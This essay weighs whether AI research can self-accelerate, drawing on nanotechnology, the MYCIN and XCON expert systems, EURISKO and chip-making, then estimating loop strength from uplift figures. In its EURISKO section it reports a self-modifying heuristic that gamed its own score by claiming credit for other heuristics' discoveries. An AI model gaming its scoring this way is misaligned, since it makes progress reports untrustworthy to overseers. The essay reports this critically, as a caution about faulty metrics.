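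In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson grants that self-copying factories could give their first owner a large and sudden advantage. The size of the advantage depends on how cheap production already was just before the factories arrived. If ordinary automated factories could make a product for $1.10 and the self-copying one made it for $1, being first would be worth little. How suddenly the advantage appears depends on the copying time, the length of the lead and whether anyone has designs ready for the new factories to make. This is the most useful part of the exchange because each of these factors can in principle be measured, though nobody has yet built a self-copying factory on which to measure them.

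### What AI's products change

Because the loop never started, nanotechnology gives no evidence about whether a self-copying technology would accelerate or fizzle out, and sceptics are wrong to list it among the loops that slowed down. It does show that reaching the threshold for self-copying can be far harder than people expect, and that carefully calculating what would happen afterwards, as Drexler did with his 36 doublings, doesn't bring the threshold any closer.

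AI companies have an advantage that assembler researchers lacked, because people pay for AI systems that are far from finished. A model that can do a quarter of a programmer's job is worth buying, while a partly working assembler would interest only researchers. AI companies can also use their products in their own research. A coding agent that a company sells to a bank can write the code for that company's next experiment, but a nanotechnology product such as a better vaccine particle doesn't help anyone place carbon atoms on silicon. Demand from customers therefore leads AI companies roughly towards automated research, whereas in nanotechnology it drew researchers away from assemblers.

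This advantage is smaller than it looks for two reasons. Revenue doesn't yet cover what the companies spend, so investors are still partly funding progress towards a threshold that nobody has reached, and they could lose patience as they would have with a factory that took 20 years to open. The last skills needed to automate AI research may also have fewer buyers than the earlier ones, because most customers want a model that finishes the task they set, not one that decides which of a thousand experiments deserves a month of computing time. A drug company might pay for that kind of judgement too, so there will probably still be a market, but it may not be big enough to cover the cost of the work.

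If an AI company's models write most of its code but it buys all its chips, it is in much the same position as Yudkowsky's 99 percent replicator, except that better software can get more out of each chip.

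## Expert systems: why programs built from hand-written rules stopped spreading

Companies built expert systems, and some of them saved a lot of money. Expert systems are the closest precedent for today's AI because they were also AI, and because one researcher tried to make such a program improve its own methods.

Stanford researchers developed one of the best-known expert systems, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives examples of its rules. One of them, slightly shortened, works like this:

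- IF the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow in air,
- THEN there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*.

MYCIN worked backwards from a question. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule whose THEN part could help, then checked the IF parts. If it needed a stain result and had no rule for deriving it, it prompted the doctor to enter the result.

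The 0.8 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose the doctor is sure of the shape and the growth in air but only 0.7 certain of the stain. MYCIN took the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplied it by the rule's factor, which gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a second rule supported the same conclusion at 0.5, MYCIN added half of the remaining 0.44, which gives 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.78. Other rules could then use this conclusion in their IF parts, and so on until the program chose a drug.

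The part of the program that did this reasoning contained no medical knowledge. The MYCIN team removed the medical rules, called what was left EMYCIN, and showed that it could work with rules about electronics or tax instead. The approach therefore looked easy to spread, since each new subject seemed to need only new rules.

### Why good advice was not enough for MYCIN

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and three less senior people each prescribed a treatment, and the researchers added the one each patient had received. Eight outside experts then judged all the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced any of them. They rated 65 percent of MYCIN's as acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the Stanford specialists and 30 percent for a medical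 student. MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the test shows only that it was about as good as the specialists.

Yet no hospital adopted it. The team had planned a trial on the wards but never ran one, and stopped developing the infectious disease rules in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the team's book on the project, gives several reasons:

- A consultation usually meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building.
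- Doctors couldn't volunteer an important fact. They had to wait until the program asked for it.
- The program ran only on large research computers, which hospitals didn't have.
- It covered only a few kinds of infection.
- Doctors at a teaching hospital didn't think they needed the help, and remained legally responsible for the treatment.
- Medical funders wanted a finished product, while the team still had research to do. After the first three years, only the AI side of the work received money.

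The MYCIN team had believed that people would adopt a good solution to an important problem. It later called this belief naive and concluded that "acceptability is different from high performance". Making MYCIN more accurate would have resolved almost none of these complaints, though better hardware would have resolved some, such as the typing and the unconnected computers.

### XCON and the cost of staying current

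The other famous system had a much more willing user, the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers ordered computers from a long list of parts, and some orders left out something essential or combined parts that didn't work together. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, and three attempts to automate the job with ordinary software had failed. In 1978 DEC and John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University began building an expert system to do it, first called R1 and later XCON.

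*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that by 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97 percent of orders for DEC's VAX-11 computers. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. But DEC had almost cancelled the project three times, because people there expected it to perform like an expert immediately and the early versions kept making mistakes.

XCON also kept growing:

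| Year | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 750 |
| About 1981 | 1,000 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1986 | 3,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

According to Bobrow and colleagues, about half of the rules DEC had added to XCON by 1986 refined how it did its existing job, and 35 percent handled new types of computer. The other 15 percent extended it to new tasks, such as planning where cables should go.

DEC also had to revise old rules. By 1987 about half of all XCON's rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Each change could affect how other rules worked, and XCON was becoming so hard to modify that DEC designed a new programming language for its successor.

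Maintaining an expert system took unusual skills. *R1 and Beyond*, Polit's account from inside DEC, describes the company's first maintenance team as mostly engineers who knew little about AI. None of them knew the language XCON was written in, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could look after it themselves. DEC then set up a programme to train people to maintain expert systems rather than do research, with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

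DEC could afford to build XCON. Bobrow and colleagues report that the system had taken more than 50 person-years of work. Even if each of those years cost $100,000, the total would be about $5 million, a fifth of what XCON saved in one year. But DEC had an unusually good use for the system. XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, so each rule could save many times what it cost. A firm that made a similar decision a few hundred times a year would have had many of the same costs but far less to gain.

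### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Rules were expensive to write because a programmer, called a knowledge engineer, had to work them out with a specialist. The engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote down some rules and ran them on real cases. The specialist then pointed out the errors, and they tried again. By the early 1980s, researchers regarded this process, known as knowledge acquisition, as the main bottleneck in building expert systems.

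Specialists often couldn't state their knowledge as general rules, although they could say what was wrong with the answer to a particular case. They also disagreed with one another. The MYCIN team had no method for combining the views of experts who thought in terms of different concepts, so it put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. When Xerox built a system to help design the paper paths in photocopiers, Bobrow and colleagues found that no single engineer had all the knowledge the system needed. Some could produce good designs but couldn't analyse them, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' work.

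Researchers tried to get programs to do more of this themselves. *Advanced Information Systems* describes TEIRESIAS, a second expert system that explained MYCIN's decisions and helped a doctor correct the rules behind a wrong one. This made corrections easier, but the doctor still had to notice the mistake and know the right answer. The MYCIN team found that such tools might be enough for very simple subjects. For complicated ones, specialists seemed to have less time to spare, and knowledge engineers still had to translate for them.

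The team also considered having a program read medical journals, but its software could handle only simplified text. Simplifying the articles would have taken as much thought as writing the rules directly.

Meta-DENDRAL learned rules from data instead of from interviews with experts. It was built to help DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and measures the pieces. Meta-DENDRAL analysed molecules whose structure chemists already knew and searched for rules about which bonds would break. It found new rules for some families of steroids, and they were good enough to be published in a chemistry journal.

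Meta-DENDRAL, a program that discovered rules about chemistry, succeeded partly because it could compare each rule directly with measurements. MYCIN used a chain of rules to reach a diagnosis, so when the diagnosis was wrong, it was hard to tell which rule had caused the error. Meta-DENDRAL also didn't find better ways of discovering rules, so its success didn't make it any better at discovering more.

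### EURISKO, a program that changed its own heuristics

Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, tried to take that extra step. His first program, AM, explored mathematics in 1976 using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. One was to look at extreme cases. AM applied it to the number of divisors a number has and arrived at the prime numbers, which have only two.

Lenat's program AM began with simple ideas about sets and rediscovered a good deal of elementary arithmetic, but then it stopped finding much of interest. It was using its old heuristics in new areas of mathematics and couldn't invent good ones for those areas. *EURISKO* describes Lenat's answer, a program of the same name that stored heuristics in the same way as any other concept. It could therefore use its heuristics to examine and change any heuristic, including the ones it was using.

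EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game in which players designed a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget and a long set of rules. The program simulated battles between its designs and looked for the features that made some of them win. Most human players chose well-balanced fleets of large ships, but EURISKO's fleet had many slow, heavily armoured ships with large numbers of small weapons. Lenat won the American national tournament with it in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

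Lenat did much of the work, though. He regularly reviewed the results, discarding weak ideas and steering the program towards better ones. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone. The game also suited the program unusually well, because EURISKO could quickly find out which fleet was better by running a simulation.

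EURISKO's ability to change itself caused a problem its designer, Lenat, hadn't expected. The program scored each heuristic on the discoveries it had contributed to. One new heuristic soon had almost the highest possible score, and Lenat found that it worked by adding its own name to the list of contributors whenever another heuristic found something valuable. A rising score was therefore poor evidence that the program was getting better, and Lenat had to move some of the code where EURISKO couldn't change it.

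In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown trace AM's early success to the programming language Lisp. AM stored its mathematical ideas as short Lisp programs and made new ones by changing the old ones slightly. For example, a program can test whether two lists are the same by comparing their first items, then their second items, and so on. If you delete the comparison, the program tests whether the lists are the same length, which is close to the idea of a number. Lisp suited mathematics so well that small changes like this often produced something meaningful.

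Heuristics didn't fit Lisp nearly as well. They were longer and more complicated, and a small random change almost always made them useless. Lenat divided each one into labelled slots, such as when to use it and what to do, so that changing one slot could produce a sensible heuristic. But slots that suited one subject didn't necessarily suit another. In a passage reprinted in Chat AI News' *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat and Brown call finding a suitable representation "just as serious a contributor to the bottleneck" as getting knowledge from people. They were trying to get EURISKO to invent new slots.

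EURISKO could therefore improve its heuristics only if somebody had given it a good way to write them down. In terms of Burtsev's reproduction number, the fraction of useful changes that survived fell as the program moved away from what Lenat had prepared, and the loop stopped. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared", but he also considered it unusual that Lenat had tried to explain why. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had followed AM up with experiments to test what caused its successes and failures. Lenat and Brown's explanation is plausible, but it comes mostly from the program's own designer and is based on very few programs.

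Lenat came to believe that programs needed common sense before they could learn much for themselves. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand, such as the fact that dead people don't buy things. He hoped that after about ten years Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. Its staff eventually entered tens of millions of statements, but they were still writing them long after the ten years were up.

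### What became of the early systems

*Time* reported that in the late 1980s Du Pont had 200 expert systems and expected to have 2,000 by 1990, while IBM had 50 and expected the number to double every year for the next few years. Forecasters predicted a $4 billion market, but *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) put its actual size at about a tenth of that.

Gill took commercial expert systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987 and telephoned the companies to find out what had happened to the systems. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were still thriving. If they failed at a steady rate, roughly one in five of the remaining systems failed each year. The catalogue left out projects that had failed before 1987, so the failure rate across all attempts was probably higher.

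Gill found that companies abandoned expert systems mainly for managerial reasons. Most of the abandoned systems hadn't failed technically or cost too much for what they did. Some users never accepted the systems, and some companies couldn't keep the people who had built them. Other companies had trouble moving from development to maintenance, or changed their priorities.

Both the technology and its management were at fault. Losing its developers hurt an expert system more than it would have hurt other software, because its rules needed constant revision and few other people knew how to revise them. If XCON's maintenance team had left, its rules would soon have been out of date. A system that could learn from its mistakes would have depended less on those people. But better rules would not have helped a system whose users didn't want it or whose company had moved on to something else.

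Expert systems didn't disappear. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes. These published successes don't show how long the systems lasted, but they show that the idea was useful. Some companies that had sold expert-system tools changed direction. IntelliCorp, a leading one, moved into object-oriented programming, a general method of organising software, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*.

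The hardware business fell much faster. Several companies sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the language most AI researchers used. The market collapsed in about 1987 because ordinary workstations and personal computers had become fast enough to do the same work for much less money. Cheaper hardware should have helped expert systems spread, although people often treat the collapse as part of their failure. Du Pont's head of AI gave affordability as the reason for his company's expansion. But the collapse did hurt investors, which made it harder to raise money for anything called AI.

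Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar weakness on a larger scale. The government began it in 1982 and spent about $400 million over ten years on computers that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions. Its planners hoped these machines would eventually hold conversations and translate languages. The announcement helped set off the rush into expert systems in the United States. The project did build working parallel computers, but ordinary chips improved so quickly that few companies wanted them. Like the breeder reactor, the project produced something that wasn't scarce, because faster computers couldn't make up for the rules an expert system lacked.

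### What learning from data changes

Modern AI models learn from data, so they can learn from journal articles as people wrote them, which the MYCIN team gave up on. This has largely removed the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Learning from data also deals with the problem that Lenat and Brown identified. A model develops an internal representation of a subject during training, so a researcher doesn't have to invent new slots for it. When a model changes a program, it uses what it has learned about programming, whereas AM and EURISKO often made changes with little information about the likely effects.

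But Lenat also decided which results were worth keeping, and people still do similar work. When Anthropic's agents worked on how to supervise stronger models, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. This matters because a program that improves itself according to a faulty score may only get better at raising its score, as happened with the heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. EURISKO's history suggests testing whether today's systems keep finding real improvements after they move to problems that nobody has prepared for them.

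Another old difficulty remains in a weaker form. Models learn best from what people have recorded, and specialists never write down much of what they know. An experienced engineer may know that a certain supplier's parts fail in damp weather but never have told anyone. This is probably less of a problem in AI research than in a hospital or factory, because researchers do most of their work on computers and leave behind code, messages and experimental results. However, they may not record why they dropped an idea.

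Maintenance should also be much cheaper. A company using a modern model for XCON's job could give it the latest parts catalogue instead of rewriting 60 rules a week. Somebody would still have to keep the catalogue accurate and check that the system worked after each update. If the employee who set up the system left, a colleague could ask the model to explain the code, which would have saved DEC's first maintenance team a lot of time. But the colleague would still need a reason to take over the system, and Gill's survey suggests that many companies never gave anyone that responsibility. Firms that adopt AI today report similar trouble fitting it into their work.

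This makes expert systems better evidence against adoption escape than against research escape. A company that builds AI models is more like DEC than like a hospital considering MYCIN, since it has skilled staff, a strong reason to maintain the system and a daily use for it. But these advantages didn't help XCON improve itself, because configuring computers faster didn't produce new rules. An AI model that speeds up AI research helps produce the next model, so EURISKO is the more relevant precedent for research escape, even though it was only one program and ran on a computer far weaker than a modern phone.

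## Computing and chip-making: feedback loops that kept running

EURISKO ran out of improvements in the 1980s, but computers have kept getting better since then. People who compare AI with nuclear power, nanotechnology and expert systems can easily overlook this, because they usually choose those three cases for being disappointing. The breeder reactor does show how a feedback loop can fail, but we can't estimate how often loops fail from cases chosen because they failed.

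A fairer test would start with a list of feedback loops drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. Such a list would be hard to make, because most technologies have a loop of some kind. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson says that groups of tools sometimes improve one another unusually fast, that these bursts usually end quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. This suggests that lasting acceleration is rare. But he doesn't list the bursts that ended, and an industry can transform ordinary life without changing the world's growth rate.

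Chip-making is also a hand-picked case, but people pick it because it succeeded. It is useful for learning what one feedback loop needed to keep running for half a century, but not for estimating how often such loops succeed.

### How one generation of chips leads to the next

A computer chip is a piece of silicon covered in tiny switches called transistors. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Computers help with each new generation:

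1. Engineers write code that describes what the new chip should do.
2. Software running on existing chips turns the description into a network of transistors and works out where to put them and how to wire them together.
3. Other software simulates the design and looks for errors, such as signals that arrive too late, before anyone pays to make the chip.
4. A factory prints the design onto silicon.
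5. Engineers use computers containing the new chips to design the next ones.

Sales provide a second loop. Smaller transistors make computing cheaper, so people find more uses for it and buy more chips. The revenue pays for more research and the next factory.

This only works if sales are large. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. If the company spent $1 billion a year on production, the same improvement would save $30 million a year and pay for itself in two months. A growing market therefore made increasingly expensive research worthwhile for chip companies. But the customers' money came from the rest of the economy, so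 this loop always depended on an outside input.

### Eighteen times the research for the same pace

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the doubling of transistor density described by Moore's law now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research effort as the number of researchers that the industry's research spending could have hired, not the number it employed. It adds up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. This measure rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7 percent a year. Research effort therefore doubled about every ten years, while chip density doubled every two.

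The 18-fold rise depends on whose research is counted. The economists' most cautious measure gives an 8-fold rise, and a broad one gives a 26-fold rise. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold rise, but Intel did 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

Chip density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, even as research effort grew to 18 times its 1971 level. If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, that much effort would have doubled density about every six weeks. Over the period's 21 to 22 doublings, each required about 14 percent more research than the one before. Had the industry kept its 1971 workforce, each doubling would have taken about 14 percent longer than the last, and chips in 2014 would have been about a thousand times as dense as in 1971, instead of about three million times.

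So chip-making had decades of exponential progress without self-sustaining acceleration. Both loops were running throughout, but the industry needed a steadily growing number of researchers just to maintain the same rate of progress. *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that this growth in effort was unsustainable and must explain much of the recent slowdown in computing power. That is plausible, although transistors are also approaching physical limits.

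Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it's odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so another doubling adds far more transistors than the first did. Measured by transistors added, researchers have become vastly more productive. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't affect the conclusion about acceleration, which depends on whether the doublings come faster.

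### Using computers and running on them

Yudkowsky's explanation is that the most important input was human thought, which computers did not supply. In 2008 he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 that were sealed so the engineers could not learn how they worked. He guessed that the doubling time, which he put at 18 months, would change by only about a month either way. He admitted that he had never worked at Intel and invited corrections from people who had.

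A reader commenting on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the post containing this thought experiment, replied that simulating a chip takes a lot of computing power, and that recent generations of chips had depended on better simulations. This is a good reason to think that old computers would have slowed Intel down by more than a month, but a weaker reason to think that computers from the future would have sped it up much. Once a chip company has enough simulations, it still has to wait for its engineers and factories.

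Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed. Each new generation of chips would make them think faster, so they would finish the next one sooner. Even if progress stalled until somebody had done ten years of thinking, engineers who thought 100 times as fast as people would finish it in about five weeks.

The figures from Bloom and colleagues show how much difference this could make. In the table, each doubling of density takes 14 percent more research than the one before, and only the size of the workforce varies.

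| Research workforce | 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 24 months | 27 months | 41 months | 80 months |
| Grows 14% per doubling, as it did | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Doubles whenever density doubles | 24 months | 14 months | 2.6 months | 5 days |

In the last row, the chips run the AI systems that do the research, and the same history of falling research productivity leads to an explosion. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, a loop fizzles only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last. Each doubling in chips took only 14 percent more, which is far below that threshold.

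The five-day figure is unrealistic because no factory can start making a new kind of chip that quickly. Yudkowsky avoids this problem only by assuming that robots and sensors speed up along with the engineers. The research spending also paid for laboratories and equipment, which wouldn't multiply just because the researchers did. Bloom and colleagues also considered that twice as many researchers might produce less than twice as many ideas, because some researchers duplicate others' work. Still, the table shows that Moore's law is poor evidence against an explosion if computers can do the research, though it is better evidence that a loop won't accelerate while people remain the scarce input.

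### Engelbart and the UberTool company

The feedback loop in chip-making ran across a whole industry. In posts from November 2008, Hanson asked whether a single group could run one alone. He imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements secret, and goes on refining the tools until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

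The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. In a passage reprinted in *Key Quotes*, he complains that most people think only of a "one-pass improvement" and miss the "regenerative interaction", in which better tools for handling symbols improve people's thinking, which helps them handle symbols better.

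In 1968 Engelbart's team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked documents that later made up the web. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson says the tools don't seem to have made the team much more productive, even at improving its tools. He doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped, because most tools need a few big ideas but also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

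Yudkowsky argued in his reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", that Engelbart's tools left the hard thinking to people. In a later post he compared Engelbart to someone who buys a bond. A $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year raises its owner's income once. Income keeps growing only if the owner reinvests the interest, and it grows slowly if the interest rate is low. Similarly, Engelbart's inventions improved his research ability only slightly, so they didn't help him invent much more. Yudkowsky agreed that the mouse eventually spread around the world, but its benefits went to the whole economy instead of building up inside Engelbart's laboratory.

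Both explanations fit what happened to Engelbart, but they imply different things for AI. If the problem was that people still had to do the thinking, an AI system that can do it removes the problem. If the problem was a shortage of small insights, the system would also have to produce thousands of them, including the kind that people get only by using a tool in their own work. An AI company could get many of the technical insights from its own models, but it would have more trouble replacing what it learns from customers.

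### AI that speeds up the code it runs on

AI systems can already find small technical improvements. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent repeatedly changed the code for training a language model, kept the changes that helped and undid the rest. In two days on a single chip, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Only about 3 percent of the attempts succeeded, but failures matter little when an agent can try hundreds of ideas without supervision.

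Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) report in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* that language models now help at almost every stage of building and running AI systems, from designing chips to saving energy. One of the easiest stages to measure is writing kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on an AI chip. A faster kernel lets the same chip do more work, including running the AI system that wrote it.

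*LLM4LLM* (2026) tested AI agents on a standard set of kernel-writing problems. On Nvidia's A100 chip, every kernel gave correct results, and 97 percent ran faster than the ordinary version in PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library. The average speed-up was 22-fold, but a few very large gains account for most of that. The geometric mean, which gives extreme results less weight, was 2.7-fold. The typical gain was smaller still, since only 39 percent of the kernels ran at least twice as fast.

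The effect on a whole AI system is smaller again, because of Amdahl's law. If a kernel accounts for 60 percent of a program's running time, making it 1.5 times as fast makes the whole program 1.25 times as fast. If the kernel accounts for only 5 percent, the same improvement speeds up the program by less than 2 percent. AI companies already use carefully tuned kernels for common operations, so they have less to gain than someone starting from ordinary PyTorch.

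This loop is tighter than the one at Intel, because AI does the engineering and can benefit from the result the same day. But a kernel can't run faster than the chip allows, so once it is close to that limit, further work achieves almost nothing, much as with Yudkowsky's compiler. New model designs need new kernels, which gives the agents more to improve. The loop can therefore keep producing gains, but only as fast as somebody comes up with new designs or better chips.

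### Should forecasts rely on analogies or mechanisms?

The chip industry's history can support either side, depending on whether we extrapolate its past trends or ask what caused them. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about which to do.

Yudkowsky distinguished between predicting from similarity and predicting from an understanding of how things work. Someone might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because of what its poison does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method works for something that has never happened before. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understood every part of the problem. For AI, Yudkowsky claimed to predict only the direction of change, not its size.

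Hanson disliked the word "analogy". He argued that every way of thinking about something leaves out some details, and that which details matter depends on the purpose. For example, a hammer's weight matters when you carry it, but its colour may matter more when you hang it on a wall. He preferred concepts that economists had spent decades testing against real growth, and thought people should test new theories on familiar events before applying them to distant ones.

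Hanson's approach can also lead to less cautious forecasts. He treats the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as a series of jumps in the rate of growth. If the series continues, he expects the next jump to bring a doubling time of between a week and a month. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky replied that Moore's law might depend on the passing of the years, on company investment, or on how much thinking researchers do. All three have risen together, so their effects are hard to separate in past data, but the three theories give very different forecasts if researchers start thinking a thousand times faster. Hanson pointed to his own economic model of machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that it took Moore's law as given and left out the possibility of minds faster than ours. Hanson answered that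 simple models normally combine the number of workers and their speed into a single quantity of labour.

Each was right about the weakness in the other's method. The record of chip-making can't show what happens when computers do the research, because it contains no such case. But a theory about faster researchers needs numbers from that record. The table of doubling times combined the record with the theory and still gave an absurd answer when it left out the factories.

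Yudkowsky's question about Intel is also the sort of test that Hanson wanted, because it concerns something familiar that people could measure. An AI company could run a similar test by giving some of its researchers last year's models and measuring how much longer they took to get results. The company would also have to test better models, since losing a tool can slow people down far more than improving it speeds them up.

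## Whether the AI research loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself

A test like that would measure one of three numbers that determine whether AI research can keep accelerating without more people, chips or money from outside. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how the three combine, and roughly estimated in September 2026 that the loop was still too weak to do this. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Both findings can be right, because AI can double the pace of research while developers still have to add chips and staff every year.

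### The condition for acceleration

Better algorithms make a more capable model, a more capable model does more research, and more research finds better algorithms. To put numbers on these links, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score. They also combine human researchers, AI systems that do research and the computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. Each link then has a strength:

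- c is the number of ECI points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent.
- e is the percentage by which research effort rises when models gain one ECI point.
- r, the return to research, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. Capability goes up by c points, so research effort goes up by e × c percent, and algorithmic efficiency eventually goes up by a further r × e × c percent. If that is more than the original 1 percent, each trip round the loop brings a larger gain than the last. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires

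r × e × c > 1

The word "eventually" in the definition of r covers the effect of diminishing returns. Let a be the percentage by which monthly progress rises when research effort rises by 1 percent, and let s be the percentage by which it rises when the algorithms are already 1 percent better. If easy ideas run out quickly, s is low or even negative. When efficiency is 1 percent higher and monthly progress is also 1 percent higher, the percentage growth rate stays the same. Growth speeds up only if monthly progress rises by more than 1 percent, which means

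s + a × e × c > 1

Subtracting s from both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives the earlier condition, with r equal to a/(1 − s). This works as long as s is below one, that is, as long as good algorithms alone don't produce accelerating progress.

Estimating r doesn't require measuring a and s separately. If progress has been steady, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The same calculation for chip-making gives about 5, because transistor density doubled every two years while research effort doubled every ten years.

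### Nine percent where fifteen is needed

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. They use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and the staff and chips of leading companies have grown at roughly the same rate.

They take c from the effect of training compute, assuming that tripling the efficiency of algorithms is as good as tripling the number of chips. Across past models, they report about 6.5 more ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so doubling compute adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.

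There is almost no direct evidence on e, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to accelerate by itself. With r at 1 and c at 0.065, e must exceed 1/0.065, or about 15 percent per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain was probably smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential METR study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI multiplied what they got done by about four, a factor called uplift. If research effort rose fourfold over 16 points, each point added ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent. The strength of the whole loop, r × e × c, would then be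 0.56.

The answer depends a good deal on the uplift. The table spreads each figure over 16 points and uses logarithmic percentages, which can be added across points. The last column assumes that labour and experiment compute each account for half of research effort.

| Uplift | Added per ECI point if effort rises as much as uplift | Added per ECI point if labour is half of effort |
|---|---|---|
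| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 times | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| 4 times | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| 8 times | 13.0% | 6.5% |
| 12 times | 15.5% | 7.8% |

The rows for 1.4 and 2 times show the low and high ends of the range in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers. On the generous reading, uplift would have to reach about 12 times to pass the threshold.

The last column is more realistic, because uplift overstates the gain in research effort. A researcher who works four times as fast still shares the same chips with colleagues, so four times the labour might produce only twice the research. Self-reports probably also exaggerate the uplift. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of problems with the sample and the framing. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such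 questions.

People may also mean different things by uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, defines it strictly. A fourfold speed-up means that Anthropic would be equally well off if it lost its AI systems but its staff did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Someone who spends half the day coding and starts to code four times as fast becomes only 1.6 times as fast overall.

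These corrections all lower the estimated strength of the loop, but the average over 16 points may hide a recent strengthening. Suppose research effort rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and to 4 times over the last six. The average would still be 9 percent a point, but the last six points would have added 16 percent each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think e is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

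The return to research is also uncertain. One 2026 estimate they cite puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent figure would exceed it. In the other direction, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort as a whole now grows fivefold a year and algorithms still improve threefold, r is 0.68 and the threshold is about 23 percent. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but with errors this large it can't establish whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

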